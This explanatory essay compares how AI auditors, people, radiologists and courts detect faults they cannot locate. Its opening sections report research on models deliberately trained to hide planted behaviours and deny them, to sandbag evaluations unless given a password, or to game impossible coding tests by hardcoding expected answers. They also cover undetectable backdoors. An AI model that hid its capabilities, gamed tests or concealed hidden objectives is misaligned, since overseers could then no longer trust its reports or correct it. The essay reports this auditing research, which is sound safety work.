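Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. They trained all the models not to admit to the behaviour. A language model acting as investigator questioned each one and made ten guesses, succeeding if any guess described the planted behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which gave the tested model many varied fragments of text to continue, raised this to 58 per cent.

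The investigator sometimes failed to name a fault despite having good evidence of it. One model becomes increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Summaries of test conversations described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. Another model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produces the answers needed to pass the tests. A tool for inspecting the model's internal activity pointed to programming problems and the format of their inputs and outputs, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

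*AuditBench* counts such runs as failures. The investigator was told that there was a planted behaviour to find, so it could have called every model defective before asking anything and been right 56 times out of 56. A test without sound models can measure how well an investigator identifies faults, but not how well it distinguishes faulty models from sound ones.

The planted models may also be less faulty than assumed. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on a smaller system, Qwen3-14B, using the unmodified Qwen3-14B as a control. Only seven showed their planted behaviour in more than half of their responses to suitable prompts and clearly more often than the control did.

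### An audit with sound models

The UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators included sound models in an exercise on *sandbagging*, in which a model hides how capable it is during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this exercise with the one by Marks and colleagues, which had no such decoys. A red team prepared five models, of which three were honest and two performed worse than they could unless the prompt contained a password. The red team also gave models harmless oddities, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives.

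A "blue team" had to identify which of five models were sandbagging. For the first 160 person-hours, its members could read the models' responses, try different prompts and examine internal activity. They caught one of the two sandbaggers but missed the other and accused all three honest models. Only one of their four accusations was correct, a lower rate than the 40% expected from picking models at random.

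In a further 80 hours, the blue team could also train the models on a few correct answers. The team caught the sandbagging model it had missed earlier, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Five models and one team are too few to give reliable error rates.

The blue team was often right that something was odd about an honest model, but it mistook the oddity for a sign of sandbagging. An auditor needs to know how often sound models look just as suspicious before concluding that a model is defective. Suppose 40 per cent of models have a hidden fault, and 90 per cent of these produce suspicious responses. If only 10 per cent of sound models also produce them, a suspicious model has an 86 per cent chance of being faulty. If 80 per cent of sound models do, the chance is 43 per cent, barely above the 40 per cent before the audit.

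An auditor can assert that something is wrong with a model before she identifies the defect, if she has seen the model behave in a way that is rare among sound models. If its probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 1.2, she doesn't need to compare it with other models, because the rules of probability don't allow a total above 1. No such rule covers an odd tone or a strange pattern of internal activity, so she has to compare the model with others that she knows are sound.

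### Repairing a model without finding the fault

Taylor and colleagues found it easier to remove sandbagging than to detect it. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. This training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues study the harder case of a *backdoor*, a planted fault that makes a model misbehave on inputs an attacker chooses. In their example, a tax authority buys a model that flags fraudulent returns, and the seller has made it pass any return in which the taxpayer writes the address in a secret way. Assuming standard encryption is secure, some backdoors are provably impossible to detect with any realistic amount of computation. But the user may be able to remove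 them anyway. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from work on self-correcting programs in the 1980s. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, so that 37 + 85 should give 22. It is wrong for 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random, and this may be one of them. Instead of asking for 37 + 85 directly, we:

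1. Pick a random number, say 41.
2. Ask the program for 37 + 41, which should give 78.
3. Ask it for 85 − 41, which should give 44.
4. Ask it to add the two results, 78 + 44, which should give 22.

The 41s cancel, so the answer is the one we wanted, but we gave the program only randomly chosen sums. All three steps are right about 61 per cent of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). If we repeat the procedure 101 times with new random numbers and take the most common answer, the chance of an error is at most about 1 per cent. We never find out which sums the program gets wrong, or whether 37 + 85 is one of them.

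Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to models whose correct outputs are close to a *linear function*, one that changes at a constant rate along any straight line. To predict the output for an input that an attacker may have targeted, their procedure picks two random inputs on a line with it and extrapolates from the model's outputs for those two. It repeats this and takes the median of the results. The attacker can corrupt the output for any chosen input, but not for most random inputs, because the model would then be inaccurate on average, which the user could discover with a few examples.

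Extending the line to make the repair magnifies small errors. In the basic version, the guaranteed accuracy can be worse by a factor of 20 times the number of input variables, or 200 for a model with ten. The user must also assume that the correct outputs are close to a linear function. The researchers have similar results for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes small decision trees, but none for language models, and they call their evidence preliminary.

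Someone who uses this method needs only a reason to think that a backdoor is possible and that the risk is serious enough to justify the repair. She doesn't have to assert that the model has a backdoor, or even believe that it probably does. Requiring her to name the defect before acting would rule out a repair that works. Afterwards she may be justified in trusting the repaired predictions, but she has learned nothing about whether the original model was faulty, so the repair's success doesn't support accusing the seller of planting a backdoor.

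### What an auditor can say

One of the behaviours in *AuditBench* is giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, while treating other users normally. Suppose an auditor examines a model like this without knowing about the behaviour. As she learns more, she can defend more specific statements:

| Grade | What she has found | What she can say |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred defect | Most models from this developer have had biases, but she hasn't tested this one | "This model probably has a bias, judging by the others. I haven't tested it." |
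| Unexplained failure | The model praised an essay in one conversation and condemned the same essay in another | "At least one of these verdicts is wrong. I don't know which, or why they differ." |
| Located defect | The verdict changes when the user claims to work at Anthropic | "The model favours people who say they work at Anthropic. I don't know what causes this." |
| Explained defect | The training data contains thousands of conversations that show this favouritism, and a copy trained without them treats everyone alike | "Training on these conversations caused the favouritism." |

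An auditor who has "located" a fault in a learned system usually knows which inputs trigger it, not which parameters produce it. This is often enough for a user to avoid the fault, but a developer may need more to remove it.

Even at the last grade, the auditor hasn't shown that the model has a hidden objective. Copying a pattern from the training data could explain the praise equally well. To defend the claim of a hidden objective, she would need evidence that the model serves the same aim in other ways, such as withholding criticism of Anthropic when nobody has asked for feedback.

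## How people and machines notice and locate faults

People often say they could tell something was wrong before they knew what. They may have noticed a real sign of the fault, or they may have made a lucky guess. To find out which, an experimenter can ask people whether each item has a fault and, separately, where it is. The experimenter also needs to include items with no fault to measure how often people raise false alarms.

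### Sensing a change before seeing it

Most people are slow to spot a change between two pictures if a blank screen briefly separates them. In *Visual Sensing Without Seeing*, Rensink (2004) showed 40 people photographs that alternated with edited copies. In each copy, something had appeared, vanished, moved or changed colour. He asked them to press a key when they felt that something was changing, and again when they could see what it was. If the second press came at least a second after the first, he counted the person as having sensed the change without seeing it.

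In Rensink's experiment, 19 of the 40 people hardly ever left a gap between sensing a change and seeing it, and nine others raised too many false alarms to be informative. The remaining 12 sensed a change on 82 of 504 trials, on average 2.35 seconds before they saw it. They also reported sensing one on 12 of the 72 trials in which nothing changed, but these false alarms came on average more than nine seconds later than the correct responses. Rensink concluded that sensing is not just a weak form of seeing. After people sensed that something had moved, appeared or vanished, they took about as long to find it as if they had started the search again.

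In *Visual sensing is seeing*, Simons and colleagues offered a simpler explanation. A person may glimpse the change, press the key, and wait to see it again before pressing a second time. Rensink's pictures repeated every 1.28 seconds, so anyone who checked would exceed his one-second limit. *Detecting Unidentified Changes* (Howe and Webb, 2014) reports that Simons and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that a limit of 1.5 seconds disqualified over 80 per cent of the people who had seemed to sense changes. A single check doesn't easily explain the 17 trials on which Rensink's observers took five seconds or more, but some observers may have lost sight of the change after glimpsing it.

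Howe and Webb showed each pair of pictures only once, so that people could not look again to check for a change. In each trial, ten people saw two photographs of the same woman. In 100 of the 140 trials, she had changed one of nine features, such as her hat or earrings. The participants said whether anything had changed and, if they thought so, chose the feature from a list.

Someone who correctly answers "yes" and then picks the wrong feature may only have been guessing. Howe and Webb therefore calculated how often guessing would produce this result. Suppose a participant says "yes" on a quarter of the trials without a change and on 73 of the 100 with one:

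1. Whenever she notices nothing, she presumably still says "yes" a quarter of the time.
2. Her 27 "no" answers are then three-quarters of the changes she failed to notice, so she failed to notice 36.
3. She guessed "yes" for the other nine.
4. With nine features to choose from, she would pick the wrong one for about eight of these.

Only wrong choices beyond those eight suggest that she noticed a change she couldn't identify. Howe and Webb ran four experiments of this kind, each with ten people:

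| What changed | Changes detected, out of 100 | Detected but not identified | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature of the woman | 73.0 | 13.0 | 8.7 |
| One feature, with the photographs upside down | 67.6 | 20.4 | 10.9 |
| Three of 30 disks, all from red to green or all from green to red | 88.7 | 24.5 | 3.2 |
| Two of 15 rectangles, whose red and green halves swapped | 56.5 | 11.2 | 7.6 |

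The difference in the last row is small enough to be chance. Swapping the halves of a rectangle doesn't change the total amounts of red and green, but turning three red disks green does, so a person can notice that the display has become greener without remembering any particular disk. Howe and Webb think people detect unidentified changes by monitoring such overall properties. They add that someone who can't pick out a changed disk may still have a rough idea of where it was.

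In *An EEG study of detection without localisation in change blindness*, Scrivener, Malik and colleagues (2019) asked 20 people whether one of several coloured squares had changed, which quarter of the screen it was in, and how certain they were. People detected 49 per cent of the changes and placed 70 per cent of these in the right quarter. Scrivener and colleagues report that people detected a change without locating it on 30 per cent of trials with a change, twice the false-alarm rate of 15 per cent. But the 30 per cent seems to be a share of only the detected changes. As a share of all changes, it is about 15 per cent, the same as the false-alarm rate.

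If we apply Howe and Webb's correction to the averages, guessing accounts for only about 7 of the 15 percentage points. This is because people could guess only about changes they had missed, and they would guess the location correctly a quarter of the time.

Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017), in *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, pointed out that scientists knew little about whether people can tell that a photo has been manipulated, or what was changed. Nightingale, Wade and colleagues (2019), in *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?*, later found in seven experiments that people noticed larger errors more often but did poorly overall. The researchers suggest that people rarely take in the relevant details. Misplaced shadows may also be hard to notice because they hardly affect the overall look of a scene.

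### A half-second look at a mammogram

Radiologists sometimes report that an X-ray looks bad before they have found anything on it. Evans, Haygood and colleagues tested this with 49 breast-imaging specialists in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (2016). In four experiments, they showed an image for half a second and asked the radiologist to rate how abnormal it looked. In three of the experiments, they also asked the radiologist to click where an abnormality was most likely to be.

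One experiment used 120 images of single breasts. A third showed a subtle abnormality, a third came from healthy women, and a third showed the unaffected breast of a woman with cancer in the other. The researchers measured performance with d′, which is 0 for someone who can't tell two kinds of image apart and rises as they get better at it. The 15 radiologists averaged 1.16 for abnormal against normal breasts. At that level, someone who made both kinds of mistake equally often would flag 72 per cent of the abnormal images and 28 per cent of the normal ones. But when the radiologists clicked on an image to locate the abnormality, they hit it no more often than chance would explain.

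Radiologists could distinguish the unaffected breasts of women with cancer from the breasts of healthy women, with a d′ of 0.59. When Evans and colleagues showed them only small patches of breast tissue, patches without any visible abnormality still gave a weak signal. This suggests that the radiologists were responding to some property of the tissue as a whole. In an earlier study by Evans's group, people without medical training couldn't do the task at all.

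Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, doubted that the radiologists had no idea where to look, because a click just outside the abnormality had counted as a complete miss and some correct verdicts must have been lucky guesses. They tested 12 experienced readers on 160 mammograms, half of which contained a single distinct mass. The table below covers trials in which the readers saw the image for a quarter of a second or a full second and correctly said that it contained a mass. A random click would have hit the mass 4.4 per cent of the time.

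| Breast tissue | Clicked on the mass after 0.25 seconds | Clicked on the mass after 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly fatty, so the mass is easier to see | 35% | 55% |
| Dense | 11% | 24% |

Many of the other clicks were close. Carrigan and colleagues also used Howe and Webb's correction. They found that lucky guesses could account for all the unlocated detections in dense breasts, where the masses were about as hard to see as in the earlier experiments.

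This is a good reason to doubt that radiologists often detect a distinct mass without any idea of its location. It is less relevant to the other abnormalities in Evans's images, some of which were tissue distortions with no clear boundary. It also doesn't explain the result for unaffected breasts, which contained no mass to locate. In that case, the radiologists were right that the woman had an abnormality, although none was visible in the image.

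Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer*, extended this work to mammograms that doctors had reported as normal, from women later found to have cancer. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk*, confirmed that radiologists do better than chance on such images, though the signal was weak. Unlimited viewing time made no consistent difference, so there may be nothing for radiologists to find by searching the image after their first impression.

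### What an unlocated alarm is worth

Suppose a reviewer raises a vague alarm about 60 per cent of defective systems and 10 per cent of sound ones, like the clerk who reported that a ledger looked off. By Bayes' rule, the value of her alarm depends on how common defects are. For every 1,000 systems she reviews:

| Share of systems that are defective | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance of a defect after an alarm | Chance of a defect after no alarm |
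|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 99 | 6% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 60 | 90 | 40% | 5% |
| 30% | 180 | 70 | 72% | 16% |

The skilled reviewer's feeling of alarm makes a defect more likely than not only if more than one system in seven is defective to begin with. The same feeling can therefore justify saying "this is probably defective" in one workplace but not another.

If a radiologist judging by first impression flags 72 per cent of abnormal images and 28 per cent of normal ones, and half the images are abnormal, then 72 per cent of her alarms are correct. But in ordinary screening, where Evans and colleagues put the share of women with cancer at about 0.3 per cent, fewer than 1 in 100 of her alarms would be correct. Even after a full examination of the images, North American radiologists call back about 10 per cent of women, so at most 3 per cent of those they call back have cancer.

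Family doctors face similar odds with sick children, very few of whom are seriously ill. Van den Bruel and colleagues studied 3,980 children seen by 121 doctors in Belgium for an acute illness. *The Role of Parental Concerns in the Recognition of Sepsis in Children* reports that only 21 of the children (0.53 per cent) had a serious infection. The doctors recorded whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even when their clinical assessment suggested nothing serious. According to *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors*, acting on that feeling could have caught two of six missed cases, but with 44 false alarms.

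About 4 per cent of these alarms, or 2 in 46, were correct. An alarm alone wouldn't justify telling parents that their child was seriously ill, but it would give a doctor good reason to examine the child again or arrange an early check.

Later studies found less value in the feeling. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling* followed 8,394 children in England with coughs and other respiratory infections, assessed by 518 clinicians. After adjustment for symptoms and other factors, gut feeling was not associated with whether the child had to come back. The feeling may still have been a reasonable response to wheezing or pallor, but a clinician who has recorded those signs can cite them directly. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, a smaller hospital study, found that a doctor's feeling that a child was seriously ill was of limited use in predicting serious bacterial infection,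 especially when the doctor was junior. A feeling that the illness would clear up by itself did help to predict that the child had no such infection.

### Finding the first wrong step

Researchers test how well language models locate faults by giving them a worked solution and asking which step contains the first mistake. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found that the leading models of the time struggled to do this even when the mistake was clear-cut. The models' answers improved on all five kinds of task when the researchers told them where the mistake was, so their main difficulty was finding it.

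*ProcessBench* (2024) is a standard test of whether a model can locate errors in mathematical solutions. It has 3,400 solutions, many of them to competition problems, in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. The model must name that step or reply that every step is correct. A wrong step may be a miscalculation, an invalid inference, a misunderstood concept or a missing condition. The model only has to find the first mistake because later steps may depend on it.

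Its usual score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty solutions in which the model correctly identifies the faulty step and the share of sound solutions that it accepts. The score is low if either share is low. A model that accepts every solution scores 0 because it never finds a mistake.

F1 doesn't measure detection separately. If the first mistake is in step 3 and the model names step 4, it gets no credit for recognising that the solution is wrong. Suppose two models each receive 100 faulty and 100 sound solutions:

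| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty solutions it rejects | 90 | 60 |
| Faulty solutions in which it names the right step | 60 | 60 |
| Sound solutions it passes | 90 | 90 |
| F1 | 72% | 72% |

A teacher who wants to know which solutions to check again should prefer model A, since it misses 10 faulty solutions and model B misses 40. A student who wants to know which line to correct may prefer model B, because it always identifies the right step when it rejects a faulty solution.

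*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that when ProcessBench appeared, the best open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, did about as well as GPT-4o but worse than o1-mini. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models struggled to find the first wrong step in a student's incorrect solution even when they were also given a correct one. Comparing the two final answers is often enough to show that the student went wrong, but the models still had trouble locating the error. These results describe models from 2023 to 2025 and may not hold for newer ones.

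Some systems score a solution one step at a time. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes one that estimates after each step whether the reasoning so far is valid, and reports the first step at which the estimate falls below 0.5. Its training method improved on a comparable one by 9.2 per cent on ProcessBench, but the best overall result came from a model trained on much more data about individual steps. A model trained on less reliable labels, called pseudo-labels, scored very low. A label that marks only the final answer as wrong does not show where the mistake is, so it is not surprising that learning to locate mistakes takes more detailed data.

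### Detecting changes inside a model

Other experiments test whether a language model can report a disturbance in its own processing. As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called *activations*. In *concept injection*, a method Lindsey introduced, researchers record the activations for text about a concept and subtract the activations for neutral text. They add the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about.

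*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detect injected concepts about 20 per cent of the time, with almost no false alarms. Lindsey describes several kinds of failure in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). If the injection is too strong, the model talks about the concept without reporting anything unusual. Sometimes it reports the injection only after it has begun to talk about the concept. Opus 4.1 never claimed to detect an injection when there was none, but some other models did.

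If a model detects only 20 per cent of changes to its activations, its silence is weak evidence that nobody has altered them. Its alarms may be strong evidence of a change, depending on how many undisturbed trials the researchers ran. If the model raises no false alarms in 100 such trials, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, by the rule of three. Suppose someone has altered the activations in 1 per cent of the model's conversations. About 6 per cent of its alarms would be correct if its false-alarm rate were 3 per cent, and about 67 per cent if the rate were 0.1 per cent.

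Models can often detect an injected concept without identifying it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports tests of two open models, Qwen and Llama, with 821 concepts. The researchers sorted each claim of detection by whether the model named the right concept, named a wrong one or was vague. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites evidence from Lederman and Mahowald that detection and identification involve separate mechanisms, and that models often make up a concept when they can't identify the real one. It also describes how Rivera and Africa trained models to detect and identify injected concepts. At best, the models detected 95.5 per cent of new concepts and identified 71.2 per cent, with no false alarms.

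A model may also contain evidence of an injection that it doesn't report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen model, which by default denied that anything had happened. A *logit lens*, which translates a model's activations at each stage of processing into the words they make most likely, showed clear signs of detection that weakened in the final stages.

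When the researchers also gave the model a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, it reported 39.9 per cent of the injections instead of 0.3 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its answers gave more information about which of nine concepts it had received, 1.05 bits instead of 0.61. Perfect identification would give about 3.2 bits if all nine were equally common, so the model narrowed down the possibilities but often didn't identify the right one.

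These experiments show that a model can contain a sign of interference that it doesn't report. They don't show that it contains a similar sign whenever one of its answers is wrong, because an injected concept is not a mistake in reasoning.

### Comparing people with machines

These results don't allow a direct comparison of false alarm rates between language models and radiologists. The models were detecting a deliberate change to their activations, and the radiologists were detecting a subtle disease. Nobody has shown that the two are equally hard to find, so a fair comparison has to use the same cases.

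*Screening mammography performance according to breast density* compares radiologists with an AI program at reading mammograms. A cancer registry recorded 143 cancers among the women within a year of screening. The radiologists had detected 100 of them and the program 96; both detected 79. Together they found 117 and missed 26. These counts don't show which was better, since either could have found more cancers by flagging more women.

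Because the true total is known, the counts can also be used to check the capture-recapture method. The basic formula gives 100 × 96 ÷ 79, or about 122 cancers, which implies that the radiologists and the program together missed only about 5. They actually missed 26, probably because some cancers were hard for both to see or were not yet visible.

AI programs used on mammograms can locate cancers accurately. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, two programs each marked the right place for 119 of 120 cancers that screening had found. But the programs also marked particular places, most often small calcium deposits, in another 120 examinations from women without a cancer diagnosis, so a false alarm can also come with an exact location.

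Radiologists' first impressions are not very repeatable. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues, 2023), 39 readers rated the same 160 mammograms twice, at least a month apart, after seeing each for half a second. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, only 13 readers agreed with their own earlier ratings at 0.6 or higher, and three exceeded 0.7. Agreement between different readers was 0.31.

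Averaging could make these impressions more useful. If one reader's ratings have a reliability of 0.31, the standard formula for combining ratings gives a reliability of about 0.82 for the average of ten readers. This would help only to the extent that the readers share a correct impression, since averaging doesn't remove a mistake they all make.

A program with fixed settings gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, but this is little evidence that we can trust it. The Qwen model reported almost no injections until the researchers added a document to the conversation, after which it reported two-fifths of them. A tester who only repeated the original question would have concluded that the model consistently detected nothing. To find out how stable a machine's alarms are, she has to vary the wording and circumstances while keeping the fault the same.

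Few of these experiments measured calibration, which requires comparing how confident people were with how often they were right. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists who were more confident that a mammogram was abnormal were no better at clicking on the abnormality. Scrivener and colleagues found that people responded faster when they were certain, but this was true of their answers in general and doesn't show that their certain answers were more accurate. The injection experiments mostly recorded whether a model reported an injection, not how confident it was.

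People and machines can also be right that there is a fault but wrong about which one. One of Carrigan's dense mammograms contained a mass and, elsewhere, a harmless feature that looked suspicious. Three of the 12 readers correctly said that the image contained a mass but clicked on the harmless feature. If that feature prompted their answer, they were right only by luck. By contrast, when the models detected an injection but named the wrong concept, the injection may really have caused them to report one.

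A named fault is therefore not reliable proof that the alarm was well founded. Requiring people and models to name a fault may even encourage them to supply one when they have only noticed that something is wrong, although none of these experiments tested that directly. A reader who says "this looks abnormal, but I can't tell where" gives her colleagues less to check than one who points to a particular spot, but she also doesn't send them to the wrong place.

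## Unidentified defects in court

A judge has to decide a case even if nobody ever identifies the defect. In the English case of Byrne v Boadle (1863), a barrel of flour fell from an upper window of Boadle's warehouse and hit Byrne as he walked past. Byrne couldn't say what anyone inside had done wrong. The court let the jury infer that somebody had been careless, because barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses when people take care. Lawyers call this inference *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

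There were two separate reasons for letting Byrne win. His accident was good evidence of carelessness, and it would have been unfair to demand details that only Boadle's staff could know. Courts have since disagreed about what to do when only the first reason applies.

### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

Under American product liability law, a company that sells a defective product must pay for the harm it causes, even if the company took every possible care. The injured person normally has to identify the defect. The main exception is section 3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of American case law that the American Law Institute published in 1998. It isn't a statute, but courts can adopt it. As Judge Porter explains in *Millentine Coates v. Ford Motor Company* (2026), section 3 lets a jury infer that a defect caused the harm, "without proof of a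 specific defect", if the accident:

- was of a kind that ordinarily happens because of a product defect, and
- was not, in this case, solely the result of causes other than a defect that existed when the company sold the product.

The claimant has to show that both conditions are more likely than not to hold. She doesn't have to rule out every other cause with certainty. A list that Porter takes from a Pennsylvania decision of 1997 gives six kinds of evidence she might use:

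1. the malfunction itself
2. expert testimony about possible causes
3. how soon the product malfunctioned after she got it
4. similar accidents with the same product
5. the elimination of other causes
6. proof that such accidents don't happen without a manufacturing defect.

Byrne's jury had to infer only that someone in the warehouse had been careless, whereas a jury applying section 3 must infer both that a defect caused the accident and that the defect was there when the product left the manufacturer. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that a defect caused the accident and, if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the defect was original. Each inference is more likely right than wrong, but the chance that both are right is only 42 per cent. L. Jonathan Cohen, on whose work the example of the concert gatecrashers is based, pointed out that civil courts usually test each part of a claim separately,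 so a claimant can win even when her claim as a whole is probably false.

### The airbags in Coates v Ford

In September 2016, Millentine Coates was driving her 2002 Ford Explorer on a highway in St Thomas, US Virgin Islands. By her account, the airbags went off for no reason, hit her and filled the car with smoke. She lost control, swerved across the oncoming lane and crashed into a hillside. The weather was clear, the traffic was light and she was sober.

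The most important evidence was the car's restraint control module, which senses crashes, fires the airbags and records both. In *Coates v. Ford Motor Co* (2025), the District Court of the Virgin Islands remarked that this record would normally settle such a dispute, because experts could compare the times of the crash and the airbag firing. But the module in Coates's car had recorded neither event, and nobody could explain why.

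Coates argued that the missing record showed that the module was faulty. The missing record is good evidence of some fault, but it doesn't favour her account over Ford's. Ford had designed the module to record any airbag deployment and any sudden change in forward speed, so a sound module would have recorded something whether the airbags caused the crash or the crash set off the airbags. Her expert also conceded that the module could fire the airbags correctly even if it recorded nothing. The missing record helps her only if modules that fail to record are also more likely to fire the airbags without cause.

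The module did contain old fault codes, some from the circuits that fire the airbags. Her expert called these "very suspicious", but he couldn't say what they meant, what had caused them or whether they had anything to do with the crash. He proposed taking the module apart to find out, but nobody did. Nor did anyone follow his suggestion to find and test a sensor at the front of the car, which might have sent the module a false signal.

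On 31 August 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the Virgin Islands, ruled that Coates's claim could not go to a jury. It had to apply Virgin Islands law, so it predicted that the islands' Supreme Court would adopt section 3 but would not apply it to a product the claimant could still inspect. Coates had the car, the airbags and the module. She argued that the missing data hurt her case as much as the destruction of the module would have. Porter answered that she had lost one source of evidence and left others unused, even after her own expert recommended them.

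The text of section 3 doesn't require the product to be lost or destroyed, although the official comments mention such cases. Judges in Arkansas, Illinois and Pennsylvania have let claimants use the malfunction theory when the product was still available, usually with little discussion. Judges in Connecticut and Nebraska, and another federal judge in Pennsylvania, have rejected this. Porter sides with them, partly because he thinks the theory already gives claimants a lot of help, since a car has usually been out of the manufacturer's control for years, whereas a falling barrel is still in the warehouse owner's hands.

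The court added that Coates would have lost even if section 3 had applied, because she had too little evidence that the defect existed when Ford sold the car. The Explorer was 14 years old, had had three owners and had been driven more than 93,000 miles. It had been in accidents in 2003 and 2015. Mechanics had replaced its engine, repaired its wiring and, at some point, changed the driver's seat without reconnecting the devices that tighten the seat belts in a crash. Coates pointed out that she had never had trouble with the car, but years of normal service made an original defect less likely.

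Porter compares her case with earlier ones in which nobody had identified the defect:

| Product | History before the accident | Could a jury infer an original defect? |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee maker | New, used once | Yes |
| Car with a steering problem | One month, 143 miles | Yes |
| Car with a brake or throttle problem | 14 years, 27,975 miles, no accidents or repairs | Yes |
| Car with an electrical problem | Four months, with a major electrical repair | No |
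| Car with an unknown internal problem | Two years, about 54,000 miles, several owners and repairs | No |
| Freezer | Eight years without trouble | No |

One car passed at 14 years and another failed at four months, so age alone doesn't explain these results. The newer car had been repaired, and the mechanic was as likely as the manufacturer to have caused the problem. Section 3 therefore excuses a claimant from naming the defect but still requires her to show roughly when it arose. The merchant with unequal totals doesn't have to show when the error arose to say that his ledger is wrong, but he would if he wanted to blame the clerk who kept the book last year.

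### An airbag that didn't open

The Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, had been more generous four years earlier. Donna Bensenberg, 85, lost consciousness while driving her 2008 Chrysler Aspen near Geneseo, Illinois. The car ran into a ditch, went airborne over a raised driveway, and landed before hitting a concrete post. A side airbag opened, but her front airbag did not, and she fractured a vertebra in her neck.

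Chrysler had designed the front airbag to open whenever the car hit a solid obstacle at 16 miles per hour or more. The car's recorder last showed 53 miles per hour, just before the car left the ground. An engineer, Bahram Ravani, estimated that the car was going closer to that speed than to 5 or 10 miles per hour when it hit the post. He concluded that the airbag system was defective, but he couldn't name a faulty part. The trial judge excluded his opinion, complaining that he "concludes the cause from the effect", and ruled for Chrysler.

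The appeals court reversed this, as Judge Rovner explains in *Bradley Bensenberg v. FCA US LLC* (2022). Under Illinois law, a claimant can show a "non-specific defect" by proving that a product failed to perform as people could reasonably expect, that nobody was using it abnormally, and that the failure had no other reasonable explanation. If the car hit the post at more than 16 miles per hour, the airbag should have opened. Ravani needed expertise to estimate the speed but didn't have to find the faulty part.

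The Aspen had also covered about 128,000 miles, and mechanics had repaired it many times. The leading Illinois case concerned brakes that failed on a car with only 7,500 miles on it, and Chrysler argued that an inference about such a new car didn't apply to an old one. Rovner replied that brakes wear out with use, but an airbag does nothing until it opens and should last as long as the car. It is also hard to damage or tamper with by accident.

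Chrysler's monitoring system had found no airbag fault at the time of the crash. Rovner took this as evidence that nothing had damaged the airbag system since the sale. It also counts somewhat against an original defect, unless the monitor couldn't detect that kind of defect. Chrysler could still make that argument to a jury, along with its expert's view that the car was going too slowly for the airbag to open. The ruling established only that a reasonable jury could find a defect on the evidence.

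Rovner doesn't discuss whether Bensenberg's family could have inspected the airbag further, so the two courts didn't directly disagree about that. They also applied the laws of different places. Rovner's court reached the opposite result in an airbag case under Indiana law. According to Midpage's *Howard Piltch v. Ford Motor*, the owners relied on their own testimony and the car's manual, and they lost because they had no expert to explain when the airbags should have opened. Without that explanation, a jury couldn't tell whether the airbags had failed.

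### Declining to look

The Third Circuit refused to let Coates rely on an unspecified defect because she might have been able to find it and hadn't tried. The ruling comes close to the witness requirement, but only for people who can inspect the product. Constructivist mathematicians, by contrast, would accept a claim about an unnamed defect if there were a sure way to find it.

In a hypothetical case, two drivers have identical cars, histories and accidents. A scrapyard crushes one car the next day through no fault of its owner, while the other stays in its owner's garage. Neither owner has had an engineer take the module apart, so they have the same evidence of a defect and are equally justified in believing that their cars were defective. But under the rule in Coates, only the owner of the crushed car may ask a jury to infer a defect.

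The rule therefore can't concern only the strength of the evidence. It also gives claimants a reason to investigate and is fair to manufacturers, who would otherwise have to answer vague charges that a few days' work might have made precise or disproved. Porter makes this kind of fairness argument when he says that a claimant who can inspect the product doesn't need help to "level the playing field". The alternative ruling, about the car's age and repairs, concerns the strength of the evidence, so it would apply equally to both drivers.

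Declining an inspection can sometimes be evidence against a defect, because claimants often have some idea of what the inspection would show. Suppose half of all accidents of a certain kind result from an original defect, and that claimants with a real defect decline inspection 20 per cent of the time and the others 60 per cent. Among 100 claimants, 10 with a real defect and 30 without one would decline. Knowing that a claimant declined would therefore lower the chance of a defect from 50 to 25 per cent.

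A claimant's failure to have a product inspected suggests that it was sound only if she could guess what the inspection would find. If she skipped the inspection because she couldn't afford it, her decision is little evidence of her car's condition. Coates never explained on appeal why nobody had opened the module, and the court didn't treat her silence as evidence that the module was sound.

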